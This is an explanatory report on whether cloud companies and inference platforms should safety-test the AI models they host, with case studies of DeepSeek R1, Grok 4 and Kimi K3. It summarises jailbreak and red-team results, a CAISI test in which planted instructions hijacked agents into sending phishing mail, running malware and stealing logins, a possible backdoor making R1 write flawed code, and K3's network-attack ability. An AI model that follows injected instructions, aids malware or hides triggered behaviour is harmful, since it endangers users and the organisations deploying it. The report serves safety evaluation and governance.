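# Should cloud companies safety-test the AI models they host? Hyperscalers and inference platforms as checkpoints before deployment

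## How third-party models reach users through cloud companies

A company that wants an AI model in its own software seldom trains one, and often never deals with the developer, the company or group that trained the model. Instead, it rents access from a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells the use of them. Hosts include the hyperscalers (the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and smaller inference platforms, such as Fireworks AI and Together AI, whose main business is running other firms' models for paying customers. Because so much AI use passes through hosts, some people have proposed that hosts should test each model for safety before selling access to it, either as their own policy or because the law requires it.

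Microsoft offers more than 1,900 models through Foundry, the AI service on its Azure cloud. Google sells its rivals' models alongside its own Gemini models. The list in Google Cloud's *Use partner models* includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Wonder.

A model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish these files for download, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access as a service, sometimes directly and sometimes under contract with a cloud company.

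### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurer's program summarises claims using Claude, Anthropic's closed model, through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock is the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The program sends the text of a claim, with an instruction, to a web address that AWS operates. AWS checks the insurer's credentials and starts recording usage for billing. If the insurer has switched on Bedrock's filters, they screen the text first. AWS's machines then run the model on the text, the filters, if switched on, screen the answer, and AWS sends it back to the program.

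AWS holds the working copy of the weights for models on Amazon Bedrock. It keeps each developer's models in a separate account, and developers cannot access these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Each customer, such as an insurer, sets its own filters by adjusting their thresholds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* says the filters block up to 88 percent of harmful content.

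For most models on Bedrock, no person reads customers' prompts or the models' answers. AWS designed its newer inference engine, the software that runs the models, so that its own staff have no technical way to access customer data. The exceptions exist because developers require them. Under AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want to use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must normally let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the text. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, however, customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic itself (Securosis, 2026).

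If the insurer buys Claude through Microsoft instead, most of these answers change. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Azure's machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* limits the Azure option to some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so a request for Fable goes to Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic's safety systems flag suspect text, Anthropic reviews it, and Microsoft bills the insurer. Microsoft therefore sells Fable but, strictly speaking, does not host it.

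### Five ways to offer a model

In the simplest arrangement, the cloud company sells the model under its own terms, as Microsoft does with models from OpenAI and others. According to Microsoft's *Data privacy*, it runs these models in its own Azure environment, isolated from any service their developers operate, and the developers do not receive customers' prompts. Microsoft's systems therefore process all the text. Microsoft can test the same copy that customers will use, within the limits of its contract with the developer, and it can decline to offer a model or withdraw it later.

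Most of the Foundry catalogue, however, comes from other suppliers, who set the licence and the price. Microsoft says that it evaluates the models it sells itself and has not evaluated the rest. Microsoft may run a listed model as a shared service or place the weights on virtual machines that one customer rents, or the developer may run everything, as Anthropic does. On the shared service, Microsoft processes the prompts and answers, and by default it filters language models for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, though the customer can turn the filter off. With Claude, Microsoft manages the account and the bill, but it can test the model only by sending prompts as a customer would, unless Anthropic grants it more access. Microsoft can remove the listing in every case.

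An inference platform can sell directly to customers or through a hyperscaler's catalogue. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 reached Azure customers through such a catalogue. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while Fireworks supplies the inference engine and computing capacity. Data passes between the two companies, and Fireworks AI says that by default it holds prompts only in temporary memory for the duration of each request. Either company could test an open model before listing it, or decline to carry it. Microsoft attaches a default filter, but its *Enable Fireworks models* disclaims any evaluation of the models' safety or security and makes customers solely responsible for that evaluation. Customers can also upload their own altered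 versions of certain open models to run on Fireworks's machines, and a test of the catalogue version would not cover these.

Routers such as OpenRouter add another layer. OpenRouter gives a program a single address for many models and picks a host for each request. According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, the default choice depends on price, speed, spare capacity, reliability, and whether the host returns well-formed tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software). Safety is not among the criteria. If one host fails, the router tries another. OpenRouter reports routing 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a month across more than 60 hosts. It screens the text that passes through its systems for child sexual abuse material, and by default it stores counts and timings but discards the text. A hyperscaler that serves a router sees only the requests sent to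 it, and if it drops an open model, the router can send that traffic to the remaining hosts. The router company could test a model by sending it prompts, and could block it for all its customers at once.

Finally, a customer can rent machines from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on them. AWS lists four ways to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, or the smaller models derived from it: two of its catalogues, a service for importing weights, and ordinary rented machines. It also tells customers' administrators how to block the model across their organisation, but warns that the blocks do not cover imported copies or models on rented machines. A cloud company that policed only its catalogue would miss the same models. The company knows who rents its machines and for how long, but to learn which model is running it would have to look inside them, which it has promised customers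 not to do. A customer can run a model on rented machines without the company listing it, so a test before listing would not apply, and the company can refuse to host the model only by closing the customer's account.

### What the developer allows

A host can test an open-weight model without any permission beyond the licence. It can copy the files to an isolated machine, remove every filter, and run the same dangerous question thousands of times. It can also retrain the model to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do without them. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, mentions that developers of open models may do this kind of retraining before release. This step matters because any user can retrain an open model the same way after release.

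A host's ability to test a closed model depends on its contract with the developer. AWS has copies of Claude's weights in its own accounts, but that does not entitle it to retrain the model or study its internals. A host that only passes requests to the developer has even less access, because it sees only prompts and answers. If the answer is a refusal, the host may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter, in which case it cannot judge what would happen if the filter failed. The developer's terms can also forbid attempts to draw out dangerous answers, and the developer can change the model after the test.

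Contracts can be negotiated, though. Anthropic got AWS to agree to human review by making it a condition of supplying Fable. A hyperscaler could likewise require deep access for testing before it lists a model. Whether the developer would agree depends on how much each side needs the other.

### Kinds of test

Hosts and their critics use the word "testing" for several different procedures. The least demanding is the file security scan, which treats a model as a piece of software that might be infected. Some file formats allow a file to run any code it contains on the machine that opens it, according to Hugging Face, which runs a large model hub (a site that stores and distributes model files). In a post he co-wrote for Microsoft, Hiep Dang of the security firm HiddenLayer describes a scan that checks open models for malicious code, known software vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and signs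 of tampering before they enter Azure's curated collection. Google blocks deployment from its catalogue when scans find a Hugging Face model unsafe, according to Google Cloud's *Explore models*. A clean scan is no evidence about what the model will write, and a model that passes can still give users good instructions for making malware.

A content test examines what the model writes. Microsoft sells a tool that uses the usual method. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, generates hostile prompts and sends them to the customer's application, and another copy grades each answer for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content, from very low to high severity. The defect rate is the share of answers above a chosen severity, so 12 such answers out of 400 give a rate of 3 percent. The rate depends on the grader, and Microsoft found that its automatic grades matched human ones less often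 for violence and hate than for sexual and self-harm content. It also depends on the topics tested, which in Microsoft's tool do not include biological weapons or hacking.

Capability tests cover those subjects. They measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The tests need specialists, realistic tasks and a lot of computing power. Ideally, the tester first removes the model's refusals, which can hide what it is able to do. The result describes the model itself, so one competent test could in principle serve every host that runs the same weights.

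The results of a safeguard test carry over less well from one host to another. The test measures whether refusals and filters work when users ask for harmful help, and it usually involves red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. They may use a jailbreak, a prompt that manipulates the model into ignoring its restrictions, or hide instructions in a document that the model will read. Because they test the model together with its filters, the result no longer applies when another host uses different filters or a customer turns them off.

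Fidelity tests compare a host's copy of a model with the developer's own by sending both the same prompts and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The copies can differ because hosts often quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. OpenRouter's settings range from 32 bits down to 4, and its documentation warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. A match shows that the host has not altered the model's behaviour on those prompts, but not that the model is safe, since a faithful copy keeps any dangerous behaviour in the original.

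### Voluntary, default and mandatory testing

A host-side test is any safety evaluation that a host runs before offering a model. When testing is voluntary, the host decides case by case and may well skip a popular model that customers want right away. A default test is one that the host runs on every model in some class under its own policy. Developers can then plan for it, and a missing test becomes noticeable, but the host still chooses the class, sets the pass mark and can abandon the policy. A mandatory test is one that the law requires before a host may offer the model. This fits a broader argument that companies supplying computing power should act as intermediaries for regulators. Lawmakers would then have to decide what counts as passing and who checks the tester.

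The Partnership on AI guidance, in an expanded version that covers hosting services, suggests that hosts could review the documentation for models that meet certain criteria before accepting an upload. They would look for evidence that someone has tested the model properly, but would not have to run any tests themselves. The guidance warns that such reviews work poorly for models that developers revise continually, and that they could turn the host from a neutral platform into a publisher.

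### When a gate is worth having

The case for testing at the host depends on the host being a chokepoint, a point in the supply chain that most use of AI models must pass through and where a few companies can refuse it. A chokepoint is useful when there are few gatekeepers and few ways around them, and when the gatekeepers can see what matters and are able and willing to refuse.

If there are only a few gatekeepers, they can agree on a standard, or a regulator can supervise them all. Three hyperscalers are easily few enough for this, but the 60 or so hosts behind OpenRouter are not. The number of gatekeepers depends on the model, because closed models reach customers through their developers and the clouds those developers choose, whereas any firm with the hardware may serve an open model if the licence permits.

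If a cloud company refuses to host a model, customers may still use it by another route, which is called leakage. They can go to another host, use the developer's own service or run the model on their own machines. Moonshot, for example, offers Kimi K3 directly and publishes instructions for running it independently. Some leakage is tolerable. A refusal does some good if it stops casual misusers, even if careful companies go elsewhere, but it does harm if its only effect is to inconvenience those companies.

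To test a model before listing it, a host needs access to the model but doesn't need to read customers' prompts. Privacy becomes an obstacle later, when the host wants to know how people are using a model it has already approved. AWS's sealed systems and Fireworks's temporary memory limit this later monitoring but don't limit testing before listing.

The condition that hosts most clearly meet is the power to refuse. They choose which models to list, and in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, for breaking the rules. Their willingness to refuse is harder to establish from documentation, because a host loses revenue when it turns a model away.

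## Microsoft's testing of DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4

In 2025 Microsoft offered two models that customers wanted but many outsiders distrusted. It put DeepSeek R1 on Azure within days of the model's release, but kept Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, away from most customers for nearly three months. Microsoft says it tested both, but it published very little about what it found, so most of the evidence comes from other people's tests and, for Grok 4, from unnamed sources.

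### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 and promoted it as a powerful model that was cheap to use. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) summarises reporting by The Verge that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hurried R1's testing and its listing in the Azure catalogue. R1 was listed before the end of January.

Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog on Azure AI Foundry* says that R1 underwent "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated assessments of its behaviour and extensive security reviews. The announcement gives no results. It also omits which harms the testers looked for, how many prompts they tried, what score would have kept R1 off Azure, and whether they retrained the model to remove its refusals before measuring what it could do.

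Microsoft scans the files of its "highest-visibility" models for malicious code and tampering, according to a post on its security blog. For R1, experts also examined the source code and red teams attacked the system. The catalogue had no label for this deeper review because Microsoft finished the work before it had created one. In the post, Microsoft cautions that no scan can catch everything and that customers should rely above all on their own judgment of the developer.

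Choosing models by visibility makes some sense, since a popular model reaches more people, but an obscure model with the same abilities gets less attention. This approach is also hard to reconcile with what Microsoft wrote in February 2025, when it repeated the claim about R1 and described the testing as similar to that of other models on Azure, which then numbered more than 1,800. If Microsoft singled out R1 for extra testing, most of those other models received less.

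Some problems would get past both a file scan and a quick round of red teaming. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which scanners can find, from a backdoor in the weights, where training has taught the model to behave differently under some condition. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (August 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike found something similar in R1. The model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, but a tester who asked R1 only for ordinary business code would not have seen it.

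Microsoft turned on its content filter for R1 by default but let customers turn it off. *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1*, by the security vendor PointGuard AI, reports tests of R1 on Azure with the filter on and off. The model failed 96.7 percent of malware tests with the filter off and 93.8 percent with it on. On requests for a computer virus, it failed 93.3 percent either way. PointGuard has an interest in bad results, though it also found that the filter helped with some other kinds of content. Still, the malware numbers are easy to believe because the default filter doesn't look for malware.

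Another security firm, Enkrypt AI, found that R1 produced content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons more readily than OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*.

### The warning on R1-0528

Microsoft came closer to publishing a result in June 2025, when it listed R1-0528, an updated version of R1. Moneypenny (2025) told customers in *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone Azure's safety evaluations. She added that researchers had found that it scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, and about the same as the original R1. She suggested that customers use the content filter and run their own evaluations. The same post reports that deployments grew fourfold, compared with R1, in less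 than 36 hours.

Microsoft knew about the weak scores and sold the model anyway, under its own terms. That may have been reasonable, since a company that uses R1-0528 to sort its own files has little reason to care whether the model would help a stranger write malware. But "evaluated by Microsoft" does not mean that a model passed. Moneypenny attributed the scores to outside researchers and gave none from Microsoft's own evaluation, so customers could see that Microsoft had tested R1-0528 but not how it did.

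### Which models Microsoft evaluates

Microsoft's current policy depends on who sells the model. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, using its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI. All other models, including Anthropic's, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to its documentation in April 2026. Just Security quoted that wording as current in August. Microsoft adds in its catalogue overview that the providers of these other models typically validate them themselves.

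Microsoft has also varied its description of the models it evaluates. In July 2025 it wrote of "rigorous evaluation" for directly sold models, while in the April 2026 overview it said only that it had evaluated them and that they were subject to internal review. Little can be concluded from this difference, because a related Microsoft page still had some of the older, stronger language in June 2026.

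Just Security argues that Microsoft has narrowed the claim it made about R1. This seems right if the February 2025 post meant what it implied about the rest of the catalogue. But the article overstates its case in calling the R1 announcement the only time a major provider has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, because Moneypenny made the same claim about R1-0528.

The division between the models Microsoft evaluates and those it doesn't matches commercial arrangements more closely than it matches risk. Grok is among the evaluated models because Microsoft listed it among the models sold by Azure in June 2026. Claude is not, although it became generally available on Foundry on 29 June, as reported in Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). This doesn't mean Claude is riskier than Grok, since Anthropic runs its own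 tests and Microsoft leaves the testing to it.

Microsoft sold DeepSeek's R1-0528 directly, but it offers DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 through the inference platform Fireworks AI. Microsoft makes no representations about how models offered through Fireworks behave or what risks they carry. Kimi K3 later became available on Azure through Fireworks too.

According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can often try open models through Fireworks before Azure sells them directly. davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing Fireworks AI on Microsoft Foundry*, a post by a Microsoft employee, recommends Fireworks to customers who need the latest models or "break-neck speed", and says that the directly sold models undergo rigorous safety and risk assessments. Customers who don't want to wait for Microsoft's assessment can therefore avoid it without leaving Azure. Yet in its own launch announcement for the service,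 Microsoft spoke of "maintaining the highest levels of safety and security". A buyer who read only that announcement could easily assume that Microsoft had checked the models.

Microsoft tells customers to run their own safety evaluations whichever kind of model they choose, but the terms it publishes for the Mistral models it sells restrict that testing. They forbid customers from bypassing the models' security or moderation mechanisms or performing "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". Read literally, this rules out jailbreak tests, which are among the tests a careful customer would most want to run. Customers using those models therefore have to depend on Microsoft's evaluation.

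Microsoft has people who could run serious tests. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, and over the past year it worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In the year to June 2026, the company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

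Microsoft could not test its whole catalogue this way. At 100 operations a year, one per model, its red team would need 19 years to cover 1,900 models. A default test for every model would have to be largely automated, and deeper testing limited to some class of models.

The report's model-level examples are all Microsoft's own models. For the image generator MAI-Image-1, testers first ran the model without filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They then turned on filters for prompts and images, attacked the filtered model, added more detectors and tested the system on a public benchmark. After a separate child safety review, they made the filter stricter, accepting that it would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft gave no such account in its announcements of R1 or R1-0528.

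### The automated safety test

Customers can run Foundry's automated safety test themselves, supplying only the address of the application to be tested. One copy of GPT-4o, which Microsoft has given extra training for the job, attacks the application, and another copy grades the answers. The attacking copy can imitate tasks such as answering questions, summarising, searching and holding a longer conversation, but the grader supports only question answering and conversation. The grader gives each answer a label and a reason for it, and the test produces a defect rate. Microsoft did not say whether it used this tool on R1.

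Microsoft is fairly open about the tool's limits. It works best in English. Its test for hateful content covers gender, race, ancestry, ethnicity and nationality, but not religion, disability or sexuality. Microsoft says its definitions of sexual, violent and self-harm content are less developed than its definition of hate. It tells customers to have human experts check the results.

The grader also makes errors. To check it, Microsoft had people and the grader rate the same 500 English texts for each kind of harm, on a severity scale from 0 to 7. At the loosest setting, two ratings counted as a match if they were no more than two levels apart. A 5 from a person and a 3 from the grader would therefore match, even though the person would fail the answer and the grader would pass it if the customer treats 4 and above as a defect. The people and the grader also worked from somewhat different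 guidelines. Every text was a single exchange, so the check shows little about how well the grader rates long conversations.

The problem goes beyond this one tool. According to the transparency report, Microsoft's researchers found significant gaps in the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of tests in which one AI system grades another. They concluded that these methods can produce unreliable findings about safety.

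Even with a perfect grader, a model with a low defect rate can still fail in rare cases. If a test of 400 prompts finds no defects, the true rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That may be low enough for insults, but it is too high for working instructions to make a nerve agent, because an attacker can keep asking and needs only one good answer.

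The tool's main omission is capability, since a model can be polite and still be able to hack or help someone make a biological weapon. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) describes Microsoft's public rankings, which partly address this omission and are based on three outside benchmarks. HarmBench uses prompts that try to draw out harmful behaviour, including cybercrime and help with chemical and biological weapons, and measures the share of attacks that succeed. Toxigen tests how well a model recognises hate speech, including implicit hate speech. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) measures how much a model knows about sensitive topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

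These rankings are useful but fall far short of a full capability test. A model may know a lot about software flaws but be unable to carry out an attack, or it may answer test questions badly but do well when given tools and time. Liu acknowledges that no single open benchmark covers the full range of safety and that many are saturated, meaning models already score too well for the results to distinguish between them. The rankings are also meant to help customers choose a model, and Liu does not describe any score that would keep one out of the catalogue.

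For customers who want to go further, Microsoft has built PyRIT, its red team's open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems, into the platform.

### What the US government found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's model-testing body, ran a much wider evaluation of DeepSeek. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the main findings in September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

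Two of the tests concerned safeguards. In the first, CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The second tested agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as sending email. CAISI planted malicious instructions to divert each agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and stole login details.

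The hijacking result matters more to an ordinary company than the jailbreak result. An insurer may trust its own staff not to ask for malware, but its claims come from strangers, any of whom could hide an instruction in a document. An agent with access to the insurer's email could do real damage if it followed the instruction. Moneypenny had warned about jailbreaks and low safety scores in general terms, but the insurer would have learned much more from a figure like "12 times".

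CAISI also measured capability, and DeepSeek's weakness was reassuring for safety. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Such findings go out of date quickly, and a host that had approved R1 would have learned little from that about the later DeepSeek V4. NIST later published an evaluation of V4, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model to date in the areas it tested, including hacking.

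The evaluation also had a political purpose. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Some of the comparisons depend heavily on which models CAISI chose, such as its finding that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The gap between 94 and 8 percent is too wide for the choice of models to explain. But those figures are for the models alone, not for Azure's service, and a host's filters might have stopped some of the requests.

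CAISI had tested R1 much earlier. In the Just Security article, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls seeing the tests within a week of the model's release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not decide what to do with them. When Microsoft listed R1, Microsoft and the government probably each had test results that customers could not see.

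### Grok 4

Microsoft was already selling xAI's Grok 3 when Grok 4 came out. Nadella had pushed to have Grok 3 ready for Build, Microsoft's developer conference, in May 2025, and Musk joined him during the keynote. Microsoft offered the model to customers free for two weeks (Sambasivam, 2025, *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*). xAI released Grok 4 in early July, days after its Grok chatbot had praised Hitler in a series of posts on X. OpenAI's new models usually appear on Azure the day they come out, but Grok 4 was not available there on its release day.

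The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, from August 2025, reports that Grok's Hitler posts alarmed people at Microsoft as they were preparing to launch Grok 4, and that the company red-teamed the model throughout July. One source called some of the early red-team reports "very ugly". Microsoft then began work on a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch.

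This account comes from people The Verge did not name, and the "very ugly" remark comes from one of them. Çıtak notes that Microsoft declined to provide a statement from a named spokesperson. The reports are not public, so "very ugly" could refer to hateful text, instructions for weapons, weak resistance to jailbreaks or all three. The general outline is better supported, because Grok 4's absence from Azure was publicly visible and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also describes a private preview before the wider release.

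That release came in late September. Microsoft wrote that it had worked closely with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design" and had run safety tests and compliance checks on Grok 4. The content filter was on by default and included in the price of $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens. Microsoft warned customers not to "deploy and forget" the model, and promised to keep hardening it and to disclose new safety scores.

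It is unclear what had changed since July. xAI may have retrained the model, Microsoft may have added instructions or filters around it, or Microsoft may have decided that the remaining problems were tolerable. The announcement discusses Grok 4's benchmark performance at some length but gives no safety scores from before or after the joint work. For more on safety, it refers readers to the model card, a summary document in the catalogue.

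The difference between these explanations matters because xAI sold Grok 4 directly the whole time. By late September Oracle's cloud offered it too, according to Tom's Hardware, though Amazon Bedrock did not. Microsoft's delay therefore mainly affected companies that prefer to buy through Azure. The delay may have helped everyone who used Grok 4, including xAI's direct customers, if xAI fixed the model itself. If the fix was a filter on Azure, it helped only the Azure customers who left it on.

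Microsoft had some leverage over xAI because a listing on Azure gives xAI access to Microsoft's business customers. It had less leverage over DeepSeek, since any host could run R1's public weights.

Two cases are not enough to show that Microsoft became more careful between January and July. R1 was released amid great enthusiasm, and Grok 4 was released just after a widely publicized scandal. Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI, one of xAI's rivals, so it may have had less to lose by delaying Grok 4 than by delaying another popular model.

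### Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google have promised less than Microsoft. Neither has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model for safety, according to Just Security. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock describes adjustable filters, and Google Cloud's documentation for Model Garden, its model catalogue, describes the security scan of Hugging Face files, but neither the filters nor the scan measures what a model can do.

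Amazon and Google may still test models privately. They have a good commercial reason not to say so, because a host that announces a test risks blame if the model later fails. Microsoft, in its blunt disclaimer, at least tells customers of Claude or a Fireworks model that it has not tested the model for them. Bedrock or Model Garden customers who find no statement either way have to guess or ask.

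### When testing pays

A simple model helps to explain why a host might test one model thoroughly and wave another through. A host gains from testing a model before listing it when

p × L × (1 − s) > C + d × m

The left side is the loss the host can expect to avoid by testing. Here p is the chance that the model has a serious defect that the test would catch, L is the loss the host would bear if it sold the model with that defect, and s is the share of the harm that would happen anyway because users would go elsewhere. The right side is the cost of testing, where C is the price of the test, d is the number of days it delays the launch, and m is the profit the host gives up per day of delay.

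Suppose that p is 5 percent, s is zero, the test costs $0.5 million, and it delays the launch by 20 days at $50,000 a day. All the figures in this example are invented. Testing then costs $1.5 million. If a bad model would cost the host $20 million in lost customers, lawsuits and repairs, the expected saving is 5 percent of that, or $1.0 million, so the host doesn't test. Now suppose the same defect would cost society $200 million, most of it borne by people who have no contract with the host. The expected saving to society is $10 million, so the test is worth running.

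| Case (all figures invented) | p | L | s | Expected saving | Cost of testing | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own losses | 5% | $20m | 0 | $1.0m | $1.5m | No |
| Society's losses | 5% | $200m | 0 | $10m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Society's losses, most harm leaks | 5% | $200m | 90% | $1.0m | $1.5m | No |
| Host's own losses, after a scandal | 25% | $20m | 0 | $5.0m | $1.5m | Yes |

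The host would start testing once its own possible loss passed $30 million. Microsoft's contracts make customers solely responsible for assessing Fireworks models, which reduces the loss Microsoft can expect to bear and gives it less reason to test, while the harm to everyone else stays the same.

In the third row, 90 percent of the harm would occur through other routes, so a test that would otherwise be well worth running is no longer worthwhile, even for society. With these numbers, that happens once leakage passes 85 percent. Leakage matters less in the host's own calculation. A host that turns down a dangerous model avoids the lawsuits and bad publicity even if every user goes to a competitor, so for the host, s should include only harm that would still hurt it.

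The last row resembles Grok 4. After the Hitler posts, Microsoft had good reason to expect problems before testing, which means a higher p in the model. With p at 25 percent, the expected saving rises to $5 million. An 80-day delay would raise the cost of testing to $4.5 million, still less than the expected saving.

Delay makes up two-thirds of the cost in the first row, so if the same test took less than ten days, the host would run it out of self-interest, with no change in the law or its liability. This may partly explain why Microsoft could test R1 and list it within days, though a test that short will also catch fewer defects, which lowers p.

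The model simplifies by assuming that the host either catches a defect or misses it, and that it acts on what it finds. Microsoft knew about R1-0528's weak scores and responded with a warning and a filter, which presumably prevented some of the harm but not all of it. The model also counts the host's lost profit as a loss to society, although much of that money goes to a rival that listed the AI model sooner. If every host had to wait the same 20 days, fewer customers would switch, and each host would lose less by testing.

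## Kimi K3: a model most firms can use only through a host

If Microsoft had permanently refused to host R1 or Grok 4, customers could easily have gone elsewhere. Kimi K3 looks like a better case for having hosts test models before offering them. Anyone may download its weights, but the model is so large that few companies own machines that can run it.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, launched K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes it as the first open model in the 3-trillion class. Moonshot had promised to release the weights but did not do so for the first eleven days. Meanwhile, it sold access through its own platform, but had too few computers to meet demand and paused new sign-ups, according to the blog Interconnected.

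Fortune (2026) put Kimi K3's price at $15 per million output tokens. That was more than three times the price of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but less than a third of the $50 Anthropic charged for Fable. American companies already used Moonshot's earlier models. DoorDash, for instance, used Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

American hosts also had legal reasons to hesitate over K3 that were unrelated to how the model behaved. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that he was considering sanctions on Moonshot. A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of training K3 on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation, and of obtaining US export-controlled Nvidia chips. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network (2026).

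### The government assessment

CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. By contrast, CAISI's early results on R1 had stayed inside the government for months.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describes two tests. The first is Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, in which a model is given 41 recent security flaws and must turn each into a working attack. The flaws are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target.

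The second test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
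| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

GLM-5.2 had been the open model with the strongest hacking skills in June. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that the two institutes did not name the American models behind the 76.2 percent average.

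A host reading these results in July could reasonably have concluded that K3 was somewhat ahead of any other open model and well behind the best models, but the scores overstate how far behind it is in what an attacker can normally get. The institutes tested the American models with their filters off, to find out the most they could do, and the public versions run with filters on. The 76.2 percent is therefore more than an attacker normally gets from an American model. K3's 32.2 percent is close to what an attacker gets from it, because anyone who downloads K3 can run it without filters. The institutes also found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

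K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An attacker can also keep trying, and if the true rate is 10 percent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access. They added that their network was easier to attack than a real one, since nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

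### What "preliminary" left out

The institutes called the assessment preliminary and ran only some of their cyber tests, because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not elaborate. But before 27 July, K3 ran only on Moonshot's platform, so testers who used it would have had to send their questions to the company they were testing. Private test questions lose their value once a developer has seen them, so testers would have had good reason to hold them back. A host that has downloaded the weights can run the tests without sending the questions to the developer.

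The overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench, so it is less certain than the estimates for the other models. The assessment doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, or how easily a stranger could hijack an agent running on K3. The institutes also didn't report testing a version retrained to remove its refusals, which they could hardly have made without the weights.

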